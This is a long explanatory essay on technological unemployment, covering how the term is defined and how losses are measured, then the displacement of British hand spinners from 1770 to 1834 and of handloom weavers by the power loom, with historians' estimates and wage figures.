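# Occupations displaced by technology, from hand spinners to translators: who lost, for how long, and whether the gains were worth it

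## What technological unemployment means and how its losses are measured

Technological unemployment is the loss of work for some time because a technology now does what workers used to do for pay. British women who spun yarn by hand lost most of their work to spinning machines in the decades after 1770. American telephone operators lost most of theirs to automatic switches in the twentieth century, and translators now face software that produces a usable draft in seconds. Few economists doubt that two centuries of such changes have made people much richer on average. There is still dispute over how many workers lost their living, how long they went without one, and whether the gains ever reached them, partly because people define technological unemployment differently and count different losses.

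### What the term covers

Economists have used the phrase "technological unemployment" for almost a century, mostly without defining it. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, searched twelve leading economics journals back to their first issues and kept 133 relevant articles that use the phrase. Of these, 85 (64%) offer no definition. In 97 articles the writers state or imply that technological unemployment can happen, and in only four do they deny it. But 67 articles leave it unclear whether the phrase refers to one worker, one occupation or a whole country, and 95 give no indication of how long the unemployment lasts. Küsters and Schneider suspect that some of the apparent agreement is a misunderstanding.

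Because the term is vague, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a machine puts half the members of one trade out of work while the national unemployment rate stays flat. A researcher who thinks of technological unemployment as something that happens to occupations would conclude that it occurred, while one who thinks of it as a rise in the national rate would conclude that it did not. Even well-known work uses the term inconsistently. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, first tie it to a widespread replacement of workers by machines and later, on Küsters and Schneider's reading, apply it to people whom a machine puts out of work only temporarily.

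Küsters and Schneider propose defining technological unemployment as "labor displacement without immediate re-employment" after the adoption of a new technique, and stating its scale and duration in each case. Displacement is the loss of a particular job or kind of work to a technology, whatever happens to the worker next. A telephone operator whose exchange closes on Friday and who starts as a receptionist on Monday is displaced but not technologically unemployed. Küsters and Schneider also follow the International Labour Organization in counting only people who are looking for work as unemployed. Applied strictly, that rule excludes a woman who stops looking because nobody in her village pays for spinning any more. The broader sense, lasting loss of work, includes her and suits the historical cases better.

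An occupation can also shrink without dismissals through attrition, meaning retirement, resignation and reduced hiring. Incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the technology arrives, may then finish their careers in it. The loss falls on later cohorts, people who reach working age afterwards and might otherwise have entered the occupation. Unemployment statistics don't count these lost openings.

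Severe job losses in one trade may not be visible in the national unemployment rate. If a trade employs 1% of the workforce and half its members lose their jobs and find no other work, the national rate rises by half a percentage point. An ordinary recession or recovery can hide a change of that size.

Keynes used the term in this economy-wide sense in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He described unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Küsters and Schneider trace the term "technological unemployment", often credited to Keynes, to the American economist Sumner Slichter, who used it in a magazine article in February 1928. They also note that Keynes was describing unemployment in his own time, a point often misread. His separate forecast of a fifteen-hour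 week a century later was not a forecast of unemployment, because people who no longer want more work are not unemployed.

### How lost work can come back

A technology that saves labour in one place can create demand for it in another. Economists call the ways this happens compensation mechanisms, and each depends on a condition that may not hold. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say described several of them in 1803.

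Building, installing and repairing the machines creates work, but this can rarely replace all the lost work on its own. If a machine took as much labour to make and maintain as it saved, at similar wages, it would not cut its buyer's costs. The new jobs also go to mechanics and engineers, wherever the machine-makers have their workshops.

The optimistic case depends mostly on cheaper output. A machine lowers the cost of a yard of cloth, the price falls, people buy more cloth, and making the extra cloth requires workers. Hans Staehle, whose 1940 article Küsters and Schneider quote, broke this into four steps: how much the device cuts the labour needed, how much that cuts the cost of production, how much the lower cost reduces the price, and how strongly buyers respond. Economists call the last of these the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price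 falls by 1%.

The simplest version has labour as the only cost and sellers who pass on every saving. Let the labour needed per yard fall to a fraction *a* of its old level. The price falls to *a* as well. With a constant elasticity *e*, sales rise to *a*^(−*e*) times their old level, so employment in the trade becomes

*a* × *a*^(−*e*) = *a*^(1−*e*)

times what it was. Employment grows if *e* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The bar goes up when labour is only part of the cost. If wages make up half of it, a machine that halves the labour per yard lowers the price by only a quarter, even ignoring the cost of the machine, and sales must still double for employment to hold. That takes an elasticity of about 2.4.

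Demand for a product can grow enough to offset the labour that machines save. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, notes that machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. The people who took the new jobs were not necessarily the weavers whom machines had displaced.

When a product such as cloth gets cheaper but people buy little more of it, they have money left for other things, which also take labour to make. This creates jobs elsewhere only if they spend the money rather than hold on to it, and spend it on goods and services that still need many people to supply them.

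Sellers may instead keep prices up and take the saving as profit. Owners can then invest it in new businesses that hire, but they can also invest it abroad or in more machines. David Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery in 1821, feared that money invested in machines would come out of the funds that paid wages.

Falling wages can also restore employment. Alvin Hansen argued in 1932 that technological unemployment would be impossible if wages were flexible enough, because employers would find a use for everybody at some lower wage. He attributed the unemployment people saw to the lag in adjustment. This mechanism works only if wages fall far enough and quickly enough, and even then "compensation" is a poor name for it, because it makes workers poorer.

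The last mechanism is new work, meaning jobs or job titles that did not exist before or are new to an industry. A lot of new work appears in the long run. A study led by the economist David Autor estimates that about six in ten present American jobs did not exist in 1940, according to SciTechDaily. But new work helps displaced workers only if it arrives while they are still of working age, is within reach of where they live, and is open to them. Schneider and Vipond (2023) reviewed the historical research in *The Past and Future of Work* and found that gender, age, education and location all shaped who got the new jobs.

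Say added that machines spread slowly enough for governments to offer work on canals, roads and churches in the meantime. Displaced workers would get this work only if a government chose to provide it.

### Random and concentrated losses

Even if all of these mechanisms work, displaced workers can end up worse off, because none of them ensures that the new jobs go to the people who lost the old ones. It therefore matters who loses their jobs. Losses are random if workers' sex, age and where they live don't help predict who is affected, and concentrated if they fall much more heavily on some groups, places, ages or skill levels than their share of employment would predict.

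Employers have often reserved whole occupations for one sex or race, so when a machine eliminates the jobs in such an occupation, the losses are almost inevitably concentrated in that group. Losses can also be concentrated by place, either because the trade was clustered in a few towns or because the replacement jobs are. The newsletter Platypus Economics reports that when English bootmaking mechanised in the second half of the nineteenth century, craft jobs disappeared in nearly every part of the country, while two counties, Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, gained nearly half of the new jobs.

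Age matters because older workers have fewer years to recover the cost of retraining. Economists in the 1930s commonly named them as the most likely victims. Within an occupation, skilled workers can lose or gain from a new technology. Schneider and Vipond summarise research finding that the change from sail to steam replaced able-bodied seamen with unskilled workers but also created demand for engineers, and that average pay was higher on steamships.

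Losses can be compared by age, between older and younger incumbents, or by generation, between all incumbents and the later cohorts who never get in. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, point out that automation often replaces the routine entry-level jobs through which young adults enter the workforce.

The exposure ratio puts a number on concentration:

exposure ratio = a group's share of the displaced jobs ÷ its share of all jobs

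A ratio of 1 means that the technology displaced the group's workers in proportion to the group's share of all jobs. Suppose women hold 30% of all jobs and 90% of the displaced ones. Their ratio is 3, and the ratio for men is 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14. Small groups can reach much higher ratios than large ones. The highest possible ratio is about 3.3 for a group with 30% of all jobs and 50 for a group with 2%, so comparisons between groups of very different sizes need some care.

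The same total loss is heavier for each worker when fewer workers share it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a technology eliminates 0.5% of a country's total earnings from work. If the loss is spread evenly, every worker loses 0.5% of their pay, which many would not notice. If it falls equally on 2% of workers, all on average pay, each loses 25%, because together they earned 2% of the country's total and lost 0.5% of that total. Their exposure ratio is 100 ÷ 2 = 50, and 50 times 0.5% gives the same 25%.

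National totals are the same in both cases. If everyone else gained 1% of total earnings from cheaper goods, the change would also pass the Kaldor–Hicks test in both cases, since the test requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

### Counting jobs and following people

Most of the evidence on past occupations consists of counts, such as the number of bootmakers in each census. The change between two censuses combines the people who left a trade with those who entered it. In a hypothetical trade of 100,000 people, 3% leave each year through retirement, death or voluntary job changes. If employers stop hiring but dismiss nobody, about 54,000 remain after twenty years, a fall of 46%. Over five years the same attrition removes only 14%, so if a trade halves in that time, some workers were almost certainly forced out. Who bears the losses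 therefore depends a good deal on how fast the technology spreads.

Bootmaking is the best-documented example. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather, and workers with the new equipment could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods. Yet Platypus Economics puts the number of bootmakers in England at about 220,000 in 1851 and about 213,000 in 1911, so the total alone does not show how much the trade changed.

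The economic historian Hillary Vipond broke down the total using more than 170 million individual census records. In *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, Vipond (2022) explains that standard census data sort the workforce into roughly 800 categories, mostly by industry, but the written descriptions contain about 15,000. The finer descriptions let a researcher separate the hand trades from the machinists and riveters within one industry. The abstract of Vipond's later paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), reports that 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Incumbents rarely lost their jobs, and the old trades shrank because young men stopped entering them. An earlier version of the research, cited by Schneider and Vipond, found that incumbents did not move into the new jobs either. Both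 findings would make sense if most of the older men kept making boots by hand until they stopped working.

Even better job counts leave out pay and hours, so they can miss a collapse in earnings when a trade keeps its workers. For the earliest cases, even the counts are missing. Schneider had no national unemployment statistics for hand spinning, so *A historical episode of job destroying technology*, published in Past & Present, relies on more than 200 qualitative sources, including parish replies to an official survey.

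Linked records show more directly what happened to people. A researcher matches a person's entry in one census to their entry in the next by name, birthplace and approximate birth year. The linked entries show whether an operator still has the same job, has found another, has moved away or has left paid work. But people who die or emigrate drop out, common names produce false matches, and women who change their surname on marriage are hard to trace, which is a problem when an occupation employed mostly young women. Modern administrative data avoid many of these problems and include earnings. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, linked the texts of patents to US records of individual workers and found that labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of workers exposed to it.

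Workers change jobs and lose pay for many reasons, so following them over time is not enough to show that a technology caused their losses. Difference-in-differences addresses this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, average pay falls from 100 to 90 in towns that adopt a machine and rises from 100 to 105 in similar towns without it. A before-and-after comparison of the adopting towns gives a loss of 10. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of 15, which is the better estimate because pay in those towns would presumably have risen by 5 without the machine.

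The estimate depends on that "presumably". If employers bought the machine first in towns where trade was already failing, the estimate will include losses the machine didn't cause. If displaced workers move to the comparison towns and push wages down there, the estimate will be too small. Any benefit that reaches both sets of towns equally, such as cheaper goods, cancels out of the subtraction. The method is good for measuring how much worse those affected did than others, but it can't settle whether the country as a whole gained.

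### Famous cases and ordinary ones

The occupations that historians and journalists choose to write about are rarely typical. Hand spinners and telephone operators are famous because machines took over nearly all their work. More often, a machine takes over some tasks and leaves the rest. The economists Freund and Mann write that automation changes what people do within their jobs long before it eliminates the jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics observed in 2022 that writing on automation tends to mention certain occupations in passing, possibly as representative examples. Cases chosen because the work vanished can show what happens to the workers, but not how often work vanishes.

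Bessen avoided the problem by starting from a complete list, the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census, and asking what had become of each by 2010. Many had disappeared, mostly for reasons other than automation. Demand for boardinghouse keepers fell, for example, and telegraph operators were no longer needed once the telegraph became obsolete. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives the breakdown as 32 occupations lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation, which leaves some 230 that still exist in some form. Even the elevator operators were displaced slowly. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about another five decades to feel comfortable riding in one alone.

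The figure has since become a common reassurance about artificial intelligence, as in Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. It is good evidence that machines rarely eliminate an entire census occupation, but much weaker evidence that they rarely take away people's livelihoods, because of what the count leaves out.

An occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers but keeps its line in the census counts as a survivor. Bessen stresses that nearly all automation in those sixty years was partial, and notes that the country had fewer telephone operators and typesetters but more receptionists and graphic designers. Partial automation can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on demand, so an occupation that stays on the list may have grown or shrunk. Census officials also merge occupations that become too small into broader ones, so Bessen had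 to trace old titles through renamed and combined categories.

Bessen also separates automation, in which a machine performs the task, from obsolescence, in which nobody wants the product any more. The distinction helps him study how computers affect the demand for labour in an occupation, but it made no difference to telegraph operators, who lost their work to technology either way. He also excludes self-service, such as the airport kiosk that shifts work from the ticket agent to the traveller. By that standard, the elevator is not quite a pure case of automation, because the passenger now presses the button.

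The count covers occupations, not the people in them, so it doesn't show where the elevator operators went or what they earned afterwards. It also begins in 1950, long after machines replaced hand spinners and handloom weavers, and ends in 2010, before the language models that now draft translations.

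## Hand spinners in Britain, 1770–1834

Until the 1770s, women and children working at home spun nearly all the yarn in British cloth, one thread at a time. Within about sixty years, machines had taken over the work completely. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider, whose 2026 article in Past & Present gives the fullest account, calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined. Historians disagree about how many of the women found other work, and about how much the machines contributed to the shortage of work in the 1830s.

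### Spinning before the machines

Hand spinners used a wheel to draw out and twist wool, cotton or flax into thread for weavers. A merchant usually supplied the fibre, collected the yarn and paid by the pound. Joyce Burnette, in her survey of women's work during the Industrial Revolution, notes that one handloom weaver could need as many as ten spinners to supply him. Since men hardly ever spun, most textile workers were women.

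*Stranded Spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) describes women who spun hardest in winter, when farms had little work for them, and stopped at harvest. It compares the arrangement to a zero-hours contract, because a spinner had work only when the local merchant had fibre for her. Spinning was especially common in East Anglia and the West Country, and later in Yorkshire and Lancashire, but women also spun in lowland villages, remote uplands and towns across Britain. Many spinners had husbands or fathers with no connection to textiles.

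Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians estimate their number by dividing the amount of yarn the country needed by what one spinner could make. In *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, Muldrew (2011) estimated that more than a million women and children were spinning in England by the mid-eighteenth century, and that spinning could bring in over 30% of a poorer household's income. His work suggests that spinners made up about 10% of England's population. Schneider's estimate is lower, at about 700,000 for the whole of Britain around 1770, or 8% of the population. In a passage reprinted in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, he puts the share among women and children at nearly one in six. On either estimate, spinning was probably the largest employment outside agriculture.

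These totals depend heavily on how fast people spun. Historians had long assumed that a spinner could spin about a pound of fibre a day. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, checked that against the account books of workhouses, spinning schools and merchants. One Essex merchant's cash book shows that a Widow Watson delivered 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758–59, or about two pounds a week. Only the very best spinners managed four pounds a week of ordinary yarn. Slower spinning means the country needed more spinners for the same cloth, and each earned less. Humphries and Schneider think Muldrew overestimated earnings because he relied on pamphleteers with a case to argue. In one of the Essex merchant's books, the nominal rate is around 10d (ten old pence) a pound, but he paid just over 7d.

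Spinning machines took away a badly paid job, but a labourer's family could need even a small winter income. In many villages, women had no other way to earn one.

### The jenny, the water frame and the mule

A spinner using a hand wheel for cotton drew out and twisted a length of loose fibre, stopped, and wound the new yarn on to a single spindle before starting again. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, of the mid-1760s, kept this stop-and-start motion but worked many spindles at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, of the late 1760s, drew out, twisted and wound the yarn in one continuous motion, and could run on water power. Samuel Crompton's mule, of about 1779, had a carriage that drew and twisted the yarn as it moved out and wound it as it moved back. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) explain in *After the great inventions* that the jenny suited the softer crosswise threads of a cloth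 and the water frame the tighter lengthwise ones. The mule could spin both kinds, from coarse to fine.

The first jennies fitted into a cottage. James Ogden described them in 1783, in an account reprinted as *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry* (2017). He recalled that people thought twelve spindles "a great affair" and that adults found the posture awkward, but that children of nine to twelve managed the machine easily and brought plenty into families that had struggled to feed them. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that two-thirds of jennies were in workers' homes, so some spinning households gained from the machine at first while their neighbours lost. By the later 1780s, however, men operated most of the larger jennies, and in Crompton's own survey of 1811 the mule, also operated by men, accounted for 90% of cotton spindles. Crompton was seeking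 compensation from Parliament for inventing the mule, so he may have undercounted rival machines.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives the usual figures for the labour saved. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s. It took 2,000 hours with Crompton's mule in 1780, 1,000 with a hundred-spindle mule around 1790, and 300 with power-assisted mules around 1795.

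The first of these numbers is hard to reconcile with the English account books. It implies 500 hours for a pound, or about eight weeks of full-time work, yet the few cotton spinners whom Humphries and Schneider traced at Marlborough in the 1750s averaged a pound and a half a week. The 50,000 hours presumably refer to much finer yarn. Maw and colleagues also argue that historians have exaggerated the gain from the first switch from wheel to machine. Larger gains came later, as the machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer workers, so even hand spinners who could compete with an early jenny could not compete with a mill of the 1820s.

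Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. For the number of spinners to hold steady, people would have had to buy more than a hundred times as much yarn.

Machines took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax, and spread unevenly. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, the mule was in general use in Lancashire and the hand jenny in Yorkshire before 1789, when Norfolk spinners were still using the most primitive methods. Hand spinners' pay often fell before their work disappeared. The same history reports that in 1791 machines were driving out the less skilled women at Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, and the rest had to spin finer thread, which took longer, for the same money per pound. In the Eastern Counties, spinners' earnings fell from 7d or 8d a day to 4d over forty years, although the cloth trade was also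 leaving those counties for other parts of England.

### Riots and a proposed tax on machines

Spinners and their families destroyed some of the machines in the 1770s, and riots broke out in Lancashire in 1779. When a parliamentary committee looked into the distress the following year, the cotton spinners, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, distinguished the jennies, which were "in the Hands of the Poor", from the patent machines, which were mostly in the hands of the rich. A family could hope to own a jenny but not a water-powered mill.

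A booklet published in 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, and Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. The booklet may be the same work as W. C. and Mather's *An impartial representation of the case of the poor cotton spinners*, a fifteen-page pamphlet from about 1780 with "a mode proposed to the legislature for their relief". One defender of machinery published *Letters on the utility and policy of employing machines to shorten labour* in 1780 in response to the Lancashire disturbances.

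The government neither restricted the machines nor supported the unemployed. *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* (Humphries and Schneider, 2021) suggests that the government accepted mass unemployment among women partly because cheap yarn raised male weavers' earnings. Parliament did protect property, passing an act in 1782 against the destruction of textiles and the tools for making them. *The Industrial Revolution* describes the act as a response to disturbances.

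### Women's work in the surveys of 1770, 1797 and 1834

Schneider used at least 200 written sources that mention whether women in a particular place could get work, and what kind. An earlier version of the research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew more than 2,200 observations from such material. The most important sources are three surveys.

Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England three times and published his and his correspondents' observations. Women could find work almost everywhere, and more than half of the places he described had spinning. Frederick Eden's inquiry into the poor, published in 1797, covered fewer places and identified only a handful where women's work was scarce or seasonal. In the 1830s the Poor Law Commission, which was investigating the cost of parish relief, asked parishes about work for women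 and children. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Nineteen percent, including some of the 34%, called the work seasonal. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning, although the commission had not asked about it.

Young and the Commission did not cover the same set of places, which could explain part of the change. Schneider therefore compared the places that appear in both surveys. Around 1770, more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than 20% reported seasonal work.

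These are percentages of parishes, so they can't be turned into an unemployment rate. A village where ten women wanted work counts as much as a town where five hundred did. The replies show whether a place had work, what kind it was, and what local people blamed when there was none. They don't show how many women were idle, for how many weeks of the year, or what became of individual women. The observers also changed. Young was a traveller with an interest in farming, while the parishes of the 1830s were explaining their poverty to a government inquiry and may have had reason to stress a lack of jobs. Still, a change of observer alone seems unlikely to explain why reports of scarce work rose from one place to half of them.

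Writing some thirty years after the first jennies, Eden found little shortage of work in his survey, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the story. His sample was small, and wool and flax spinning were not yet fully mechanised, so the result doesn't contradict Schneider's. But it does suggest that the worst of the collapse outside the cotton districts came after 1797.

### Why the mills did not take the spinners

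The mills created far too few jobs to replace hand spinning. Schneider calculates that factory work directly created by the new machines employed less than 1% of the British population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. About 7.5% of the population would have had to find something else to do. The gap is smaller if all textile work, including weaving, is counted. The census table that Burnette reproduces lists 635,000 women and girls in textiles in 1851. That is still fewer than the 700,000 spinners of 1770, even though the population had more than doubled, but the census missed many women who worked.

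The mill jobs were also far from where many hand spinners lived. Owners built the early mills beside fast-flowing rivers, which powered them, often in isolated spots, and the later steam-powered mills clustered in the factory towns. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could have taken such a job only if her whole family moved, and the mills had little work for her husband. Humphries and Schneider explain that owners struggled to recruit at first and that many resorted to pauper apprentices, orphans who came without families.

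Men got the best of the new jobs. Mule spinning took more strength than the earlier machines, and male spinners fought to keep women out of it. In Glasgow they violently attacked women who worked mules and the employers who hired them. Women and girls made up 57% of the workforce in a large sample of factories in 1833, most of them textile mills, but Burnette shows that only a third of these female workers were 21 or older. A woman of thirty earned about a third of what a man did. Even so, factory pay in the 1790s was roughly double the long-run average for hand spinning, so a girl who lived near a mill could be better off working there, despite the fixed hours and often unhealthy conditions.

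Almost everyone who lost work was a woman or a child. No census recorded who held which jobs in 1770, but if women and children did 40% of all paid work, their exposure ratio would have been about 2.5, the highest possible for a group of that size.

The loss also fell mainly in winter. Women on farms worked chiefly around the harvest and rarely in winter, when they had relied on spinning. A woman who lost her spinning could still earn something in August and then have nothing until spring. This helps explain why so many parishes reported irregular or seasonal work and only 14% reported none. Counting only women with no work at all therefore misses much of the damage.

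People across the country had spun by hand, so spinning machines reduced incomes even in places that had none. Low-wage farming counties suffered most, because families there had depended on women's earnings to supplement the men's. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* adds that the effect on family income probably varied with who lived in the household. Single women had been able to live independently by spinning, though not comfortably, and they had no husband's wage to fall back on.

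The same paper dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, when its main sources end. Fifty years is longer than most working lives. A woman who was 25 when machines undercut her in 1784 would have been 75 in 1834, so most of the women who lacked work in the Commission's returns must have been from later generations, the daughters and granddaughters of spinners, in villages where no other work had replaced spinning. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not regain its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

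### Whether weaving absorbed them

Earlier historians were much more optimistic. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who were critics of the factory system, wrote in 1919 that workers did not try to stop spinning machinery again after the riots of 1779. They thought this was because expanding trade soon absorbed the workers whom machines displaced, and weaving could employ the rest. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the passage and broadly accept it. Cheap yarn set off a boom in handloom weaving, which was easy to learn and could be done at home, and many former spinners took it up. Some local evidence supports this view. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that machine spinning seemed to hurt the hand spinners at Kendal at first, but that the complaints did not continue.

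The Hammonds were probably right about Lancashire in the 1780s and 1790s, but their claim fails for the country as a whole, mainly because the extra weaving was concentrated in the northern textile districts while the spinners had been everywhere. Weaving also couldn't have grown enough to employ them all. If each weaver needed ten spinners and all ten became weavers, the trade would have had to grow elevenfold. The lack of riots after 1779 is weak evidence too, since women who worked alone in scattered cottages were badly placed to riot, however much they had lost.

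Some women outside the north did find other work to replace spinning. Lacemakers in Bedford could earn six shillings a week in the late eighteenth century, about 50% more than women earned for farm work, and around 1800 women who plaited straw for hats earned four to six shillings. According to Burnette, a lace-net machine of 1809 destroyed the old lacemaking trade, though it created some work embroidering the machine-made net, and straw plaiting declined once trade with the Continent became freer in the 1820s. Some of the women without work in the 1830s, or their mothers, had therefore lost two livelihoods.

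### Choice, farming and population

Humphries and Schneider dispute the view that women left paid work by choice, as men's wages rose and families preferred to have the wife at home and the children at school. They argue that spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen substantially, though historians still debate the exact course of wages. Families that were choosing comfort would not have turned to parish relief in such numbers. The Commission's question is also evidence against this view, because the Commission asked what work was available, not how many women wanted it.

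Choice was part of why some women stopped working. Burnette thinks the wives of prosperous farmers gave up managing dairies because they could afford the leisure. *The Industrial Revolution* mentions women who were content to live on parish relief and even destroyed their wheels, and calls them the idler sort. But women who gave up spinning when it paid 4d a day were responding to a collapse in pay that the machines had helped to cause.

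The strongest rival explanations concern the countryside. Britain's population nearly doubled between 1770 and the early 1830s, so more women were looking for work, while farming needed fewer of them. In the grain-growing east, where women's farm employment fell most, women had often harvested with the sickle but did not use the heavier scythe that was replacing it. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private holdings, peaked in the first two decades of the nineteenth century and left many women without the cow they had kept and the fuel they had gathered on the common. The introduction to *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750–1850* describes gangs of women going from parish to parish looking for temporary farm work.

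Schneider's before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, because they all operated between 1770 and 1834. A difference-in-differences study could separate them better by comparing the change in women's work in spinning areas with the change in farming areas that had done little spinning in 1770. If women's work declined as much in those farming areas, changes in farming and population would be the main causes.

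Even that result would leave the machines as a partial cause of the women's unemployment, since neither enclosure nor the scythe ended hand spinning. In an earlier century, village women with less farm work could have spun more. The changes on the land help explain why the women found so little other work, and so why their displacement led to decades of unemployment.

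## Handloom weavers and the power loom, 1780–1860

The cheap yarn that took away the hand spinners' work made weavers prosperous for about a generation. Mills turned out more cotton yarn than the existing weavers could use, and nobody yet had a machine that could weave it profitably. Weavers' pay rose, and tens of thousands of people took up the trade. Between 1806 and 1820 their pay more than halved, yet the number of weavers went on growing and did not fall until the 1830s. About half of the fall in pay came while power looms were still very rare, so the power loom did not cause the whole decline, although it is usually blamed for it and did eventually end the trade.

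### The weavers' good years

Cotton weavers usually worked at home for a manufacturer who paid by the piece, much as hand spinners did. Acemoglu and Johnson give rough counts of 108,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1788, 184,000 in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, roughly estimates the peak at nearly a quarter of a million around 1810–20, when about one British man in ten wove cotton.

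In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. To find out what happened next, Allen worked backwards from the price of cloth:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

He used a standard printing cloth, 29 yards long, which took 87,696 passes of the shuttle, or "picks". A good weaver made 100 picks a minute but spent about 35% of his time setting up the loom and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65. In a 47.5-hour week, the weaver finished just over two pieces.

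By this estimate, weavers earned no more than labourers around 1790, but clearly more for about twenty years from the late 1790s. Acemoglu and Johnson date the weavers' golden age earlier, from about 1780 to 1800, and note that piece rates for muslin at Bolton fell after 1800. If they are right, pay in part of the trade began to fall before anyone ran a power loom at a profit.

### Why a slow machine could pay

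Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, proposed a mechanical loom in 1784 after some Manchester gentlemen told him about the glut of yarn. His first version took two men to operate, and he spent about £30,000 on improvements without producing a profitable machine. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a better loom in 1803, but it managed only 35 effective picks a minute, little more than half the speed of a good hand weaver.

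Allen gives three reasons why such a slow loom could compete. A mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. The women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, also of 1803, coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, whereas hand weavers had to stop weaving to do this. With the dressing done in advance, one woman and an assistant could mind two looms. She would make about 55,000 picks in a thirteen-hour day, against 37,000 for the man at home.

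Allen then calculated the return on a mill of 100 looms at the prices of 1800–14. Investors expected 10% to 15% a year. With a dressing machine, the mill would have returned 10% if its looms made 36 picks a minute and 15% if they made 38, which is very close to what Horrocks achieved. At 30 picks it would have lost money. Without the dressing machine, Horrocks's loom would not even have covered its running costs.

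These results depend on the high price of cloth, which depended on hand weavers' earnings. Allen estimates that if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have sold for 249d a piece instead of 279d. A power loom would then have needed to run at about 64 picks a minute to be profitable, a speed looms reached only around 1820. Weavers' high earnings therefore let manufacturers profit from a poor machine while they improved it. Allen thinks the power loom might never have been worth inventing without those years of high earnings.

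Allen's best evidence is from Ulster. Power looms needed only slight changes to weave linen, yet manufacturers there still relied on hand weavers in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost about a shilling a day. They began to install power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the population and wages had risen. This is good evidence that cheap labour delays the use of a machine, but weaker evidence about invention, since Ulster's manufacturers could buy looms that others had already developed. Cartwright was also building looms in the late 1780s, when, by Allen's figures, weavers earned about as much as labourers.

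### Faster looms and cheaper cloth

Mechanics kept improving the power loom, while the hand weaver's speed stayed much the same. The speeds below are Allen's, and the hours are calculated from the number of picks in his standard piece.

| Loom | Effective picks a minute | Loom hours per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Hand loom, good weaver | 65 | 22 |
| Horrocks, 1803 | 35 | 42 |
| Power looms, about 1820 | 65 | 22 |
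| Roberts, 1822 | 76 | 19 |
| Power looms, 1836 | 100 | 15 |
| Kenworthy and Bullough, 1842 | 130 | 11 |
| Power looms, 1860 | 200 | 7 |

Buyers would not pay extra for hand-woven plain calico. Once mills could supply as much as the market wanted, a hand weaver could charge no more for weaving a piece than it cost the mill. A power-loom weaver who earned 11 shillings a week, Allen's figure for 1818, and minded two looms for 72 hours would have cost the mill 38d a piece in labour at 35 picks a minute, but 13d at 100. Steam, buildings and machinery added to the mill's cost, but the total fell with every gain in speed, and a hand weaver who took 22 hours over a piece had to accept less for it.

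Some accounts exaggerate the gap in output between power-loom and handloom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate that by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Allen's loom speeds give a ratio of about three in 1822 and four in 1836, assuming two looms and a thirteen-hour day. John Maxwell, an MP who took up the weavers' cause, gave a similar figure in the Commons in 1835, when he put the power loom's advantage at fourfold (Hansard, *hand loom weavers*).

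### Why pay fell before the machines spread

Acemoglu and Johnson use a wage series by the statistician George Wood, in which hand weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Workers in cotton mills, many of them women and children, earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820. Hand weavers went from earning about twice the mill wage in 1806 to about a fifth less than it in 1820.

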